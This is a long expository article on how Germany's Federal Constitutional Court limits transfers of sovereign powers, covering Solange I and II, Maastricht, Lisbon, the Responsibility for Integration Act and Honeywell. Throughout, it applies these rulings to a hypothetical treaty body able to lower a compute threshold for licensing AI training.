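# German Constitutional Court limits on transferring powers to supranational bodies

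## The Basic Law's rules on giving powers to international bodies

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law (Grundgesetz) of 1949, allows the country to transfer public powers to the European Union and other international bodies. It also limits these transfers, and the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe enforces the limits. The Court worked most of them out in disputes about European integration, above all in its rulings on the Maastricht Treaty (1993), the Lisbon Treaty (2009) and the European Central Bank's PSPP bond-buying programme (2020).

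The same limits would matter for an international body with power over artificial intelligence. A treaty might require companies to get a licence to train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computation, and create a body that may lower this threshold by majority vote. A company in Munich could then come to need a licence without anyone in Berlin having voted on the change. No German court has ruled on such a body, so whether Germany may agree to this in advance, when it joins the treaty, has to be inferred from cases on other subjects, including grain deposits, preserved mushrooms and patents.

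### The articles and their majorities

The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany (1949)* provides in Article 20 that all state authority derives from the people, who exercise it through elections and other votes and through legislative, executive and judicial bodies. Under Article 38, voters choose the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in general, direct, free, equal and secret elections. Article 79(3) prohibits amendments that affect the principles of Article 1 (human dignity) and Article 20, the division of the country into Länder (the federal states), or the Länder's participation in principle in making laws. Even a unanimous parliament therefore could not authorise advance agreement to a movable threshold if that agreement damaged the democratic principle itself.

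Outside that core, the rules depend on what Germany is agreeing to and with whom. Under Article 59(2), parliament must pass a federal law, the act of approval, to consent to treaties that regulate the country's political relations or touch on subjects of federal legislation. Article 24(1) allows the Federation to transfer sovereign powers to international organisations "by a law". Article 23 is the special rule for the European Union. Vranes (2013) explains in *German Constitutional Foundations of, and Limitations to, EU Integration* that parliament added it when the Maastricht Treaty widened European powers, because most lawyers thought Article 24 too weak a basis for further integration. Article 23 commits Germany to a Union that respects democracy, the rule of law and subsidiarity (the higher level acts only where the lower cannot act well enough), and that protects basic rights about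 as well as the Basic Law does.

Article 80 allows a statute to empower the federal government, a federal minister or the Land governments to issue statutory regulations, provided that the statute specifies the content, purpose and scope of the power. A minister could therefore lower a licensing threshold within the statute's limits without a new vote in the Bundestag. Article 80 names only German authorities, so an international body would need to receive its power under Article 23 or 24.

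| Route | Purpose | Vote in the Bundestag | Role of the Bundesrat (the chamber of the Land governments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 59(2) | Consent to a treaty | Majority of votes cast | May object; must consent where the subject requires it |
| Article 24(1) | Transfer to a body other than the EU | Majority of votes cast | May object; must consent where the subject requires it |
| Article 23(1), second sentence | Transfer to the EU | Majority of votes cast | Must consent, by a majority of its votes |
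| Article 23(1), third sentence | EU treaty changes and comparable rules that amend or supplement the Basic Law, or make that possible | Two thirds of all Members | Two thirds of its votes |
| Article 80(1) | Statute allowing statutory regulations | Majority of votes cast on the statute, none on each regulation | May object to the statute; must consent to some regulations |

The Bundestag can override an objection from the Bundesrat, but not a refusal of consent. Overriding an objection takes a majority of the Bundestag's Members, or a two-thirds majority if two thirds of the Bundesrat objected. The two-thirds rule in Article 23 counts all Members of the Bundestag, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the bill.

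According to *Zum Begriff der Souveränität und zur Übertragung von Hoheitsrechten* (2023), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), most legal scholars treat the act of approval under Article 59(2) as also the law that transfers the powers.

### What counts as a transfer

Vranes summarises the common understanding of sovereign powers as the state's competence to regulate legal relationships through legislation, administration and adjudication. In its *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974), the Federal Constitutional Court warned against taking the word "transfer" literally. When Germany transfers a power, it opens its legal order so that law from another source becomes directly valid inside the country. The research service quotes a 2022 version of this definition, which adds that the outside law applies without any German body having to implement or execute it.

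In practice, the test is whether the body's decision takes effect inside Germany by itself. The Unified Patent Court, which a group of EU states created by a separate treaty, easily meets it. In its 2020 reasoning on that treaty, which the blog Unitary Patent reproduces, the Constitutional Court treated the act of approval as conferring judicial functions on a supranational court, because the patent court has exclusive competence over certain disputes and its decisions are enforceable.

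The parts of the Maastricht Treaty on cooperation in security, justice and home affairs are an example of an ordinary promise between states. Wiegandt (1995), in *Germany's International Integration*, reports that the Constitutional Court refused to hear complaints against these parts because they had no immediate supranational effects. Any further action would need separate agreements. The promise to cooperate created no new legal duties for people living in Germany.

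Under the AI treaty, Germany would probably have transferred sovereign powers if the body's lower figure itself obliged the Munich company to seek a licence. If the figure obliged only the German state to change its own statute, Germany would probably have made an ordinary promise, and the company's duties would stay the same until the Bundestag acted. The Bundestag could refuse, but this would breach the treaty, so its freedom may be limited in practice. Lawyers disagree on whether the constitutional limits should apply to such cases.

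Scholars cited by the research service hold that Germany may transfer one or several powers but never its public authority as a whole, and that it must be a member of the receiving body with some say in its decisions. One commentary adds that no body may receive the power to place Germany under new obligations in international law. Read literally, that view would be a problem for almost any treaty body that can change a threshold. Transfers must also be revocable in principle, although the research service notes that the Court sounded more cautious in 2020, when it observed that Germany cannot simply take such powers back.

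### Precedence and the two Solange decisions

Transferring powers to the EU also means that national courts and authorities must apply an EU rule over a conflicting national rule. The EU Court of Justice and the Constitutional Court agree that this is the normal result, but they explain it differently, and most of their later conflict comes from that difference.

A German trading company held a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of corn semolina but used only part of it, so it forfeited a deposit of DM 17,026.47 under the rules of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner. The company thought this violated its fundamental rights. The EU Court of Justice upheld the deposit scheme in 1970. In the extract reprinted in Europa-Universität Viadrina's *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft*, the court reasoned that Community law comes from an autonomous source and that its uniform validity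 would suffer if courts tested it against national rules, so the validity of a Community act could be judged only under Community law.

The administrative court in Frankfurt was not satisfied and referred the question to the Constitutional Court. The 1974 decision is known as Solange I, from the German for "as long as". By five votes to three, the Constitutional Court accepted the referral and put a condition on the precedence of Community law. As long as the Community lacked a catalogue of fundamental rights that a parliament had adopted and that matched the Basic Law's, German courts could ask the Constitutional Court to test Community rules against German fundamental rights. In a conflict, those rights would prevail until the Community institutions had resolved it. The judges said they could forbid German authorities and courts to apply a Community rule, but could not annul it. They unanimously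 upheld the deposit.

Justices Rupp, Hirsch and Wand dissented. They argued that if each country tested Community law against its own constitution, a rule might apply in some member states and not in others. They also thought the difference between "invalid" and "inapplicable" was only one of wording. The majority replied that an exception for imperative constitutional law does not call Community law into question, just as a state does not question foreign law when it declines to apply a foreign rule that offends its basic principles. The dissenters did have new evidence on rights protection, because fifteen days earlier, in Nold, the EU Court of Justice had declared that it could not uphold measures incompatible with the fundamental rights that the member states' constitutions protect.

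Twelve years later the Constitutional Court changed its position on that point. A German authority had refused an importer's application to bring in 1,000 tons of preserved mushrooms from Taiwan because of a Community measure protecting the market. In Solange II, published in English as the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 22 October 1986* (1986), the judges found that European protection of fundamental rights had become essentially equivalent to the Basic Law's. They relied chiefly on the European Court of Justice's case law, including Nold, and on a 1977 declaration by the Community's institutions. As long as that general level of protection lasted, they would no longer test Community legislation against German fundamental rights. Wiegandt reads this as a procedural truce in which the Court kept its jurisdiction but stopped exercising it. That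 seems right, since review still depended on the level of European protection, as it had in 1974, but the default became not to review.

The 1986 decision also explained why Community law took precedence in Germany. International law does not by itself require a state to put a treaty above its own statutes, so precedence depended on the German act of approval, which had ordered it. On this account, precedence can extend only as far as the Basic Law allowed parliament to go when it passed that act. The European Court of Justice's account sets no such limit. The Federal Constitutional Court also held that Article 24(1) does not authorise parliament to abandon the identity of the constitutional order by encroaching on its basic structures.

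Part of the ruling applies to any international organisation under Article 24(1), not only the European Communities. If such an organisation can encroach on the essence of fundamental rights and German legal protection no longer applies, essentially equivalent protection must replace it. That generally means independent courts that can examine both facts and law, hear the parties properly and sanction violations. An international AI body whose decisions could stop a company's work would plausibly fall under this requirement, since Article 12 of the Basic Law protects the freedom to practise an occupation.

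### How a case reaches the Court

Solange I reached the Constitutional Court through a referral from another court, and Solange II through a complaint by the importer. Article 94 now lists the main ways to bring a case before the Court (Bayerische Landeszentrale für politische Bildungsarbeit, *Beilageblatt zum Grundgesetz*, 2025). Older rulings cite Article 93, which contained this list until 27 December 2024.

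In a dispute between state organs (Organstreit), supreme federal organs, and others with their own rights under the Basic Law or an organ's rules of procedure, can ask the Court to settle the extent of their rights and duties. The Green group in the Bundestag used this procedure over the European Stability Mechanism, a euro rescue fund that member states founded by a separate treaty. Vranes reports that the Court held in June 2012 that treaties so closely related to EU law count as EU matters, so the government must inform the Bundestag about them comprehensively and in good time. Separately, the federal government, a Land government or a quarter of the Members of the Bundestag can ask the Court to review whether a statute is compatible with the Basic Law.

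Any person may bring a constitutional complaint, but only against public authority and only for a violation of that person's own rights. The Federal Constitutional Court describes the complaint as an extraordinary remedy, separate from ordinary appeals, and as by far its most common type of case. In a case about the European Patent Office, the court confirmed that nobody can bring a complaint directly against an international body (*Headnotes to the order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2022*, 2022). The court can review the German act of approval, and whether the body has since fallen below the minimum protection of fundamental rights required by the Basic Law.

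A citizen who objects that a treaty takes power from parliament cannot base a constitutional complaint directly on the democratic principle in Article 20(1) and (2), because it is not among the rights listed in Article 94. The list does include Article 38, which protects the right to vote. In the Maastricht case, on a complaint from a former high-ranking Community official, the Constitutional Court linked Article 38 to the democratic principle. It reasoned that the right to vote includes a share in legitimating state power, and that this share loses its content if the Bundestag gives away too much of its decision-making power. This gave every voter standing to challenge a transfer of powers.

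Critics found this a stretch, and they have a point about the wording, since Article 38(1) covers only how Germans elect the Bundestag. Wiegandt collects the objections. Volkmar Götz wrote that the Court had reached the merits through the eye of a needle. Christian Tomuschat objected that anyone could now sue on behalf of the public, which German law does not generally allow. In 1983 the Court had denied that acts of parliament could violate an individual right under Article 38. But governments and the parliamentary majorities behind them seldom sue over treaties they have just approved, so without suits by voters, many transfers might never come before a judge.

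The Court has since widened voters' right to challenge transfers of power. In the patent court case, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 13 February 2020* (2020) recognise a voter's right to insist that parliament transfer powers only in the prescribed way, including by a two-thirds majority where Article 23 requires it. The law firm Boehmert & Boehmert notes that only 35 of the chamber's more than 600 members had voted on the act of approval. The Court declared the act void by five votes to three, on the complaint of a single person. The Bundestag passed a new act, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 23 June 2021* (2021) records that opponents challenged this too, again invoking Article 38.

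The patent court treaty needed a two-thirds majority because it was closely tied to European integration, even though the court stands outside the EU's institutions. An AI treaty that replaced or adjusted a threshold in EU law might well need two thirds for the same reason. An AI treaty with no such tie would go through Article 24(1), which requires only an ordinary majority.

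## What parliament may hand over: the Maastricht and Lisbon rulings

The Solange decisions concerned fundamental rights, while the Constitutional Court's Maastricht ruling of 1993 and Lisbon ruling of 2009 concerned democracy. The Court considered how much of its power the Bundestag may give away and how well the Bundestag must understand what it is giving. Each case arose from a treaty that enlarged the powers of the European Union. The judges allowed Germany to ratify both treaties, but set conditions that have mattered more than the results.

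### The complaints against the Maastricht Treaty

The member states signed the Maastricht Treaty on 7 February 1992. It founded the European Union on top of the existing European Communities, added tasks in areas such as education, health and consumer protection, and set out three stages towards a common currency. In the last stage, an independent European Central Bank would run monetary policy for the participating countries. The Bundestag passed the act of approval by 543 of 568 votes, and the Bundesrat agreed unanimously.

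Manfred Brunner, a former chief of staff to the German EC Commissioner Martin Bangemann, and four Green members of the European Parliament brought the Maastricht case to the Federal Constitutional Court (König 1994, *Das Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Vertrag von Maastricht*). The Federal President waited to sign the ratification document until the court had ruled.

Brunner argued that the Bundestag was losing its role as Germany's lawmaker. Citing estimates by Bangemann and Commission President Jacques Delors, he told the Court that Community law already determined nearly 80% of the rules in economic law and had prompted nearly half of all German statutes. He said the new treaty would let other governments outvote Germany on more subjects and put monetary policy beyond any parliament's control. He objected most to Article F(3), under which the Union was to provide itself with the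 means to attain its objectives. Brunner read this as giving the Union the power to decide its own powers (Kompetenz-Kompetenz), and so to take any further power it wanted.

The Court admitted only Brunner's complaint and tested the Maastricht Treaty only against Article 38, according to the English summary of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 12 October 1993* (1993). The Court gives its reasons in Part B of the full German text, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *BVerfGE 89, 155* (1993). Brunner had standing as a voter because the judges tied Article 38 to the Bundestag's powers.

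Brunner's other claims failed. He said that abolishing the Deutsche Mark would violate the freedom of occupation and the right to property, but Article 88 of the Basic Law expressly allows Germany to transfer the Bundesbank's powers to a European central bank. He also said that free speech would suffer if citizens had to influence European rather than German bodies. The judges replied that this freedom protects a person's part in public debate but does not guarantee any particular setting for it.

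The four Greens wanted a referendum because they thought the treaty touched the part of the Basic Law that nobody may amend, so that only the people could approve it. The Court answered that the Basic Law gives individuals rights under the existing constitution, but no right to a procedure for making a new one. The Greens had also invoked Article 20(4), the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order. That right applies only when no other remedy is available, and the complainants were able to challenge the treaty in court.

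### What the Bundestag must keep, and what it must be able to foresee

Brunner lost on the merits too. The judges accepted much of what he had described. Any country that joins a body with powers of its own loses influence and must follow the body's decisions even when outvoted (part C I 2 a). But the judges did not think this violated the democratic principle, because otherwise no democracy could join an organisation that decided anything by majority. The legitimacy of majority decisions comes from the act of approval, in which the Bundestag debates the consequences and accepts them in advance.

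Majority voting alone does not make a treaty body unconstitutional, but the Court limited what parliament may accept in advance. Headnote 4 of the Maastricht judgment requires the Bundestag to keep tasks and powers of substantial weight, because the peoples of the member states legitimate the Union mainly through their national parliaments. The European Parliament could only support this legitimation, since Europe still lacked much of what a democracy needs, such as a shared public debate and authorities with which citizens can communicate in their own language. If too many tasks moved to the Union, national parliaments would become too weak to legitimate what it did. The judges did not say how much weight is substantial, but they were satisfied that the Maastricht Treaty left enough.

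The Court held in part C I 3 that an act of approval violates Article 38 if it does not specify clearly enough which powers Germany is transferring and what programme of integration the treaty intends. Otherwise parliament would in effect grant a blanket authorisation, and the Community could use powers that nobody had named. A treaty need not be as precise as a German statute, since other governments must also agree on its wording. The legislature need only be able to foresee Germany's rights and duties, which matters most where the body will act with direct legal force inside the country.

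Parliament consented only to a foreseeable programme, so its consent does not cover later essential changes to that programme. If European institutions apply or develop the treaty in a way that the act of approval no longer covers, the resulting acts would not bind Germany, and German authorities would have to refuse to apply them. The same goes for an interpretation that amounts to extending the treaty (headnote 6). The Court announced that it would examine whether European acts stay within the transferred powers, and its present ultra vires review originates there.

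The judges then applied these standards to Brunner's examples. They read Article F(3) as a statement of political intent because it named no institution, procedure or majority for using the supposed power. Treaty articles that confer a power normally specify all three. The German government, the Bundestag, the other member states and the Commission all agreed with this reading. The Court warned that if European institutions ever treated the article as a source of power, their acts would have no legal force in Germany.

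Monetary union was a harder case, because nobody in 1993 could know which countries would join or when. Heads of state and government would decide by qualified majority which countries met the entry criteria on inflation, public deficits, exchange rates and interest rates. A protocol to the treaty put figures on these criteria. The judges found this process foreseeable enough (part C II 2 d). A majority could settle disagreements about facts and forecasts but could not depart from the criteria, and the protocol required unanimity for rules on their details, so nobody could soften them without Germany's consent. These figures are the closest thing in the ruling to a threshold in an AI treaty. A treaty body that could move its threshold by majority vote would lack this safeguard.

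The Court made one large exception to its demand for parliamentary influence. It accepted an independent central bank, while admitting that this independence almost completely removes the influence of the Bundestag and the voters (part C II 3 a). It did so because parliament had amended Article 88 to allow it, and because experience suggested that an independent bank protects the value of money better than politicians who need short-term approval. The Court said that this justification does not extend to other policy areas, so an independent expert agency for AI probably could not rely on it, even if its members knew far more about the subject than any parliament.

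Both sides welcomed the ruling. The Independent reported that the eight judges were unanimous, that Chancellor Helmut Kohl called the decision a milestone on the road to European unity, and that Brunner thought the Court had in effect taken the complainant's side. "Monetary union is dead," Brunner said. The government deposited its ratification the next day, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (1993), and the treaty took effect on 1 November. Brunner was wrong about the currency, which began in 1999, but had a better case on the law, because the Court had given later complainants a standard they could use even though it rejected this complaint.

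### Lisbon: the treaty passes and a German statute fails

The member states signed the Treaty of Lisbon on 13 December 2007. It took over much of the failed European constitution. It moved police and criminal justice cooperation into the supranational part of the Union, and several of its clauses let governments change the Union's rules without a new treaty. These changes removed part of the basis for the 1993 Maastricht ruling, which had relied on unanimity among the states and on the lack of direct effect in Germany.

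The challengers to the Lisbon Treaty included the Bundestag group of the party Die Linke, 53 Members of the Bundestag and several other individuals. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) upheld the act approving the treaty and a related amendment to the Basic Law. But it held that an accompanying statute, meant to strengthen the rights of the Bundestag and the Bundesrat in European matters, violated Article 38(1) in conjunction with Article 23(1) because it gave both chambers too little say. Germany could not complete its ratification until a better statute was in force. All eight judges agreed on the result, and seven on the reasons (para 421).

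The Lisbon ruling's main new idea is the responsibility for integration (Integrationsverantwortung). The Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the government have a permanent duty to keep control over how Germany's transferred powers develop (para 245). Even after voting on the treaty, parliament remains responsible for how it works (para 413). Under the Maastricht ruling, parliament had to foresee the programme of integration when it consented. The Lisbon judges added that it must also take part later, whenever the rules change.

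The Court thought this necessary because the Union could not supply enough democratic legitimacy of its own. Under the seat allocation planned for the European Parliament, a member from Germany would represent about 857,000 citizens and a member from Malta about 67,000 (para 285). The Court did not call this unconstitutional, reasoning that the Union need not meet a state's standard of electoral equality as long as it exercises only the powers its members have conferred on it (para 278). But its legitimacy must grow with its powers, and if it did not, Germany would have to press for change and, in an extreme case, refuse to take part any further (para 264). An international AI body would normally have no directly elected assembly, so on this reasoning it would depend even more on national parliaments for its legitimacy.

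The Court also treated the right to leave as evidence that Germany remained sovereign. The Lisbon Treaty was the first to give every member state an express right to withdraw, without stating reasons and even against the will of the others (paras 329-330). This right showed that membership was revocable, as the Court required (para 233).

### Blanket authorisations

The Court stated the rule against blanket authorisations in 1993 and explained it most fully in paragraphs 236 to 239 of the Lisbon ruling. When citizens do not decide a matter themselves, the decision is democratically legitimate only if they can hold parliament accountable for it. German institutions therefore may not give the Union an open-ended power to exercise public authority, especially authority that is directly binding in Germany.

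In paragraph 237, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that anyone who sets up an international organisation must expect it to develop a will of its own, even when it keeps to its mandate. An act of approval can only outline a programme, and parliament cannot predict everything that will happen within it. The court also accepted that institutions tend to hold on to what they have achieved, to claim the implied powers they need for their tasks, and to read their powers in the way that makes them most effective. It regarded these tendencies as part of the integration that the Basic Law permits.

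In the next paragraph, the Court limits that trust. The judges were concerned about powers that are unspecific or that institutions can develop dynamically, and about institutions that can enlarge their own remit. Such institutions may go beyond the agreed programme and end up determining their own treaty foundations, which would give them the competence to decide on their own competences. The Court thought the danger greater if the institutions also had the last word on what the treaty means, without even a restrained outside check. The EU Court of Justice disagrees and has its own arguments for a single final court.

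Paragraph 239 of the Lisbon ruling gives parliament two ways to respond to a dynamic treaty clause. Parliament must reject the clause if it amounts to a blanket authorisation. If the clause can still be read in a way that preserves national responsibility, parliament may accept it, but must enact safeguards in German law that let it exercise that responsibility effectively. The second option explains why the judges told parliament to control how Germany's representative votes, rather than telling the government to renegotiate the treaty with 26 other countries.

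Choosing between the two options takes considerable judgement because the ruling gives no formula for when a clause is too open-ended to save. Paragraph 242 comes closest to a test. It treats a power as needing domestic safeguards if its substance becomes clear only through later legal acts and if institutions can change the decision procedure on their own. A power to set "appropriate" limits on AI training would fit this description much better than a power to lower one named figure for one stated purpose. The narrower power could still raise difficulties if the treaty set no minimum for that figure.

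### The areas that must stay largely national

The Lisbon judges also returned to the question of how much substance the Bundestag must keep. They denied that the state has to retain a fixed quantity or particular kinds of power (para 248). A political union may reach into traditional core areas of the state. But the member states must keep enough room to shape economic, cultural and social conditions (para 249), and the Court named the matters that it considered especially important for a democracy's ability to govern itself (para 252). It then took them one at a time:

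- **Criminal law** (para 253). What a society punishes depends on its moral views and its history. The Union may harmonise rules for particular cross-border matters, under narrow conditions, and must leave the states substantial room.
- **The use of force** (paras 254-255). The Bundestag must approve each deployment of the armed forces abroad, and no European rule may replace its decision. Joint command centres and joint procurement are acceptable.
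- **Taxing and spending** (para 256). The Bundestag must keep overall responsibility for revenue and expenditure. A supranational body may not determine the type and amount of citizens' taxes and charges to a substantial extent.
- **Social policy** (paras 257-259). German legislators must take the fundamental decisions themselves, and securing a minimum standard of living must remain primarily a task of the states.
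- **Culture** (para 260). This covers schools, family law, language, parts of the media and the position of religious communities.

The rule on military deployments is absolute, but in most of the other fields the Court accepts European action that is necessary for coordination across borders (para 251).

Scholars soon objected that this list has no basis in the Basic Law. Article 79(3) does not reserve family law or school policy for the German state, and Article 23 contains no catalogue of subjects that parliament may not transfer. The judges described the listed matters as ones that people have "always" considered crucial for self-government, which is a selective historical observation. Critics could also point to paragraph 248, where the Court says that the state need not keep any predetermined types of power, although it names several in the paragraphs that follow.

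The defence of the list is that citizens can choose between a government and an opposition only if important decisions are left for them to choose about, and if they can follow those decisions through public debate. In 2009 that debate still took place largely within national and linguistic borders (para 251). On this view, the list adds nothing to the democratic principle in Article 20 and only identifies the subjects on which that principle would suffer most if decisions moved somewhere German voters could not follow or influence them.

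The Lisbon ruling's argument from democracy supports some of its five protected areas better than others. It clearly supports the budget, since a parliament that cannot decide on taxes and spending has little to offer voters, and the Basic Law has its own provisions on the armed forces. Family law has a looser link to democracy, and different judges might have drawn up a different list. Critics seem right that the five areas cannot be derived from the text of the Basic Law. But the list had less effect on the outcome than the attention it received would suggest, because the Court found that the Lisbon Treaty respected it.

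The 2009 list does not mention AI, and rules on the safety of large training runs depend less on language and tradition than school policy does. They would also be meant to coordinate across borders. A treaty would come closer to the protected areas if it required states to imprison people who train models without a licence, since criminal law is the first item on the list. Paragraph 249 also includes the conditions for serious interference with fundamental rights among the essential areas, but its examples, imprisonment and confinement, are much more severe than a licensing duty for companies.

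### The ladder of consent

Most of the Lisbon ruling's practical effect comes from paragraphs 306 to 328. The treaty contained several procedures for changing the Union's rules or extending its action, some of which did not require ratification by the member states. The judges decided what form of German consent each procedure needs. The stronger form is a statute under Article 23(1), passed with the majorities described earlier, and the weaker is a decision of the Bundestag, and of the Bundesrat where its rights are involved. Without the required consent, Germany's representative in the European Council (the heads of state or government) or the Council (the ministers) may not agree to the change.

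Under the ordinary revision procedure in Article 48(2) to (5) of the Treaty on European Union, a conference of governments agrees on amendments, generally after a convention of national and European politicians has prepared a proposal. The amendments take effect only when every member state has ratified them, which Germany does by statute. States usually change treaties this way, and the Court had no objection, provided that the convention's proposals do not bind the governments (paras 307-308).

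**Simplified revision.** Article 48(6) allows the European Council to change any of the provisions on the Union's internal policies without a conference. These provisions take up 172 articles and include the internal market and the monetary union. The European Council may not increase the Union's competences, and its decision takes effect only once the member states have approved it under their constitutional requirements. The judges held that this approval is not a lighter requirement than ratification (para 312). They reasoned that the German legislature can hardly foresee what such a decision might contain, and that the decision is so closely tied to the division of powers that it generally counts as a transfer. Approval therefore always requires a statute, with a two-thirds majority where Article 23 demands it.

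The general bridging clause, Article 48(7) of the Treaty on European Union, lets the European Council move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority voting in the Council. The European Council can also replace a special legislative procedure with the ordinary one, in which the European Parliament has an equal say and the Council normally votes by majority. Either change needs a unanimous European Council and the European Parliament's consent, and any national parliament can block it by objecting within six months. Military and defence matters are exempt.

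The Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany's representative may agree to a bridging decision only after the Bundestag and the Bundesrat have passed a statute (para 319). Such a decision gives the Union no new subject to regulate and requires governments to be unanimous. But a government that gives up its veto gives it up for every future proposal on that subject, and its representative may not always realise how much is being lost (para 318). The judges found parliament's right to object insufficient because it is weaker than ratification. The same requirement of a statute applies to a special clause on family law with cross-border effects.

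Special bridging clauses in other articles allow the same switch for certain foreign policy decisions, parts of labour law, parts of environmental policy, the Union's long-term budget, and projects that only some member states pursue together. Using them requires no statute, because the treaty describes the subjects precisely enough for parliament to have known what it was agreeing to. But the Bundestag must still approve each time before Germany's representative can give up the veto, and so must the Bundesrat where the rules on legislation require it.

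Under paragraph 320 of the Lisbon ruling, the law may set a time limit for the Bundestag's decision, but it may not treat the Bundestag's silence as approval once the time has run out. Paragraph 413 adds that the legislature cannot consent in the abstract, in anticipation of future proposals. The judges wanted Members to take political responsibility for a particular decision, and nobody can hold them to account for a deadline that passed without a vote. For comparison, the judges cited a British statute of 2008 that also required parliamentary control over such decisions.

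The flexibility clause, Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, lets the Council act where the treaties set an objective but provide no specific power to reach it. The Council must be unanimous, and the European Parliament must consent. An older version applied only to the common market. The Lisbon version covers nearly everything in the treaties apart from foreign and security policy, and the judges saw a risk that it would give the Union a blanket authorisation and let it decide its own powers (para 328). They avoided striking the clause down by requiring a German statute every time the Union uses it. Paragraph 328 cites both the ordinary and the two-thirds majority rules, while paragraph 417 cites only the ordinary one, so it is not obvious when a two-thirds majority is needed.

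If parliament could tell from the treaty what would change, it can approve the change by a decision. If it could not, or if the change comes close to creating a new power, the Court requires a statute. These requirements do not apply to the ordinary use of powers that Germany has already transferred. When the Council adopts a regulation by majority under an existing power, the Bundestag does not have to approve it, and Germany must follow it even after voting against it. Under an AI treaty, whether parliament had to approve a lower threshold in an annex would therefore depend on whether lowering it counted as using an existing power or as changing the treaty.

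### The Responsibility for Integration Act

The statute that the court found unconstitutional in 2009 let the two chambers object to bridging decisions and police the principle of subsidiarity, but it did not require their consent. On some subjects, the Bundestag could not object if the Bundesrat disagreed (para 415). A 2006 agreement between the Bundestag and the government could not fill the gap, because its legal nature was unclear and its content was insufficient (para 410).

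Parliament passed a replacement later that year, the Responsibility for Integration Act. The English text of the Bundestag's *Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz* follows the judges' scheme almost rung by rung:

| Route | Consent the Act requires | Section of the Act | Lisbon ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revision | Statute, directly under the Basic Law | None | Paras 307-308 |
| Simplified revision | Statute | 2 | Paras 309-312 |
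| General bridging clause, and the one on family law | Statute | 4 | Paras 315-319 |
| Special bridging clauses on foreign policy and the long-term budget | Decision of the Bundestag, in some areas also of the Bundesrat | 5 | Paras 320-321 |
| Special bridging clauses on labour law, the environment and cooperation among some states | Decision of the Bundestag, in some areas also of the Bundesrat | 6 | Paras 320-321 |
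| Flexibility clause | Statute | 8 | Paras 325-328 |

Section 6 of the English version mistakenly refers to Article 331 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The German text in Lexmea's *Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz* refers to Article 333, the clause that the judges discussed.

Under the Act, Germany's representative must vote against any proposal to use a bridging clause or the flexibility clause unless the necessary statute or decision is in place. The representative may not abstain either. Under EU rules an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision, so a government could otherwise let a change through without voting for it. Because these steps all require unanimity, the Bundestag can block them for the whole Union by not acting.

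Other provisions cover cases outside the main set of requirements. Extending European criminal law to new areas of crime requires a statute (section 7). A move to a common European defence requires a Bundestag decision before the European Council votes and a statute afterwards (section 3). Under the "emergency brake", a member state can halt certain proposals on social security and criminal law by referring them to the European Council, and the German government must use this brake if the Bundestag tells it to (section 9). The government must also inform both chambers as early as possible and, within two weeks of forwarding a proposal, explain what it would mean for the Union's treaties and whether it is necessary (section 13). The other provisions would be less effective without this duty, since Members cannot take responsibility for a change they learn about on the day of the vote.

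Section 1 limits the Act to matters concerning the European Union. If Germany joined an AI treaty outside the Union whose body could change binding rules, the Act would not require the German delegate to vote no when the Bundestag had not decided. Parliament could write a similar rule into the act of approval, but it would be effective only if the treaty gave Germany a veto. Without one, other members could outvote the delegate and lower a threshold even if the delegate followed the Bundestag's instructions.

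## Checking the body afterwards: ultra vires review, identity review and the PSPP ruling

The Maastricht and Lisbon rulings mostly concern what parliament must do before it transfers a power, or before governments extend one. A body can still go too far later, with powers that parliament transferred quite properly. The Constitutional Court has two ways of dealing with this. In an ultra vires review, the judges ask whether the body has acted outside the powers that Germany gave it. In an identity review, they ask whether an act touches the core of the Basic Law that Article 79(3) protects from amendment. (The article *Constitutional review of EU law after Honeywell* adds the fundamental rights review of the Solange decisions as a third, but the Court stopped exercising that one in 1986.)

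The Court described ultra vires review for many years before it first found a breach, in its May 2020 judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

### Honeywell and the test for an ultra vires act

In 2003, a car parts supplier in Schleswig-Holstein hired 56 unemployed people on fixed-term contracts to cope with busy periods. Thirteen of them were 52 or older. German law normally required employers to have an objective reason for a fixed term longer than two years. Parliament had just lowered the age at which this rule stopped applying from 58 to 52, to help older people back into work. One of the thirteen sued, arguing that the time limit in his contract was invalid.

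While his case was pending, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the same German provision in Mangold. It held that the provision discriminated against older workers because it applied on the basis of age alone, and that national courts must not apply it. Germany still had until December 2006 to implement the directive on age discrimination, so the EU judges also relied on an unwritten general principle, which they traced to international treaties and the constitutional traditions of the member states. By the Constitutional Court's count, only two of the 15 member states then had an express ban on age discrimination in their constitutions. The Federal Labour Court followed Mangold and found for the employee. His employer complained to the Constitutional Court that the EU judges had exceeded their powers.

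The complaint failed. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 6 July 2010* (2010), known as the Honeywell order, the judges looked for a middle course. They shared the worry of the 1974 dissenters that free review by national courts could break up EU law. But if no national court ever checked, EU institutions would have sole control over the treaties, even where they interpreted a treaty so boldly that they in effect amended it. The Court therefore kept its power of review but set conditions that make a finding rare:

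1. The EU Court of Justice must first have had the chance to rule on the act. The Constitutional Court has to refer the question to it, unless its case law has already settled the matter.
2. The Constitutional Court must start from the EU Court of Justice's answer and accept it even where German judges would have decided otherwise. The EU judges have a margin of error, which ends only where their reasoning becomes arbitrary.
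3. The body must have exceeded its powers manifestly.
4. The breach must shift powers away from the member states in a structurally significant way.

Only the Constitutional Court may make the finding, so a local court that thinks an EU rule goes too far cannot simply ignore it.

The Court explained the last two conditions more fully in 2020. A shift is usually structurally significant if the Union could lawfully have done the same thing only after a treaty amendment, or through a treaty clause that needs the German legislature's consent (para 110). Ultra vires review thus supports the consent requirements of the Lisbon ruling.

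Paragraph 113 of the 2020 judgment stretches the ordinary meaning of "manifest". Under it, a breach can be manifest even if scholars and politicians have defended the act, and even if showing the breach takes careful and detailed interpretation. The structural condition is therefore probably more useful than the word "manifest" for predicting a ruling.

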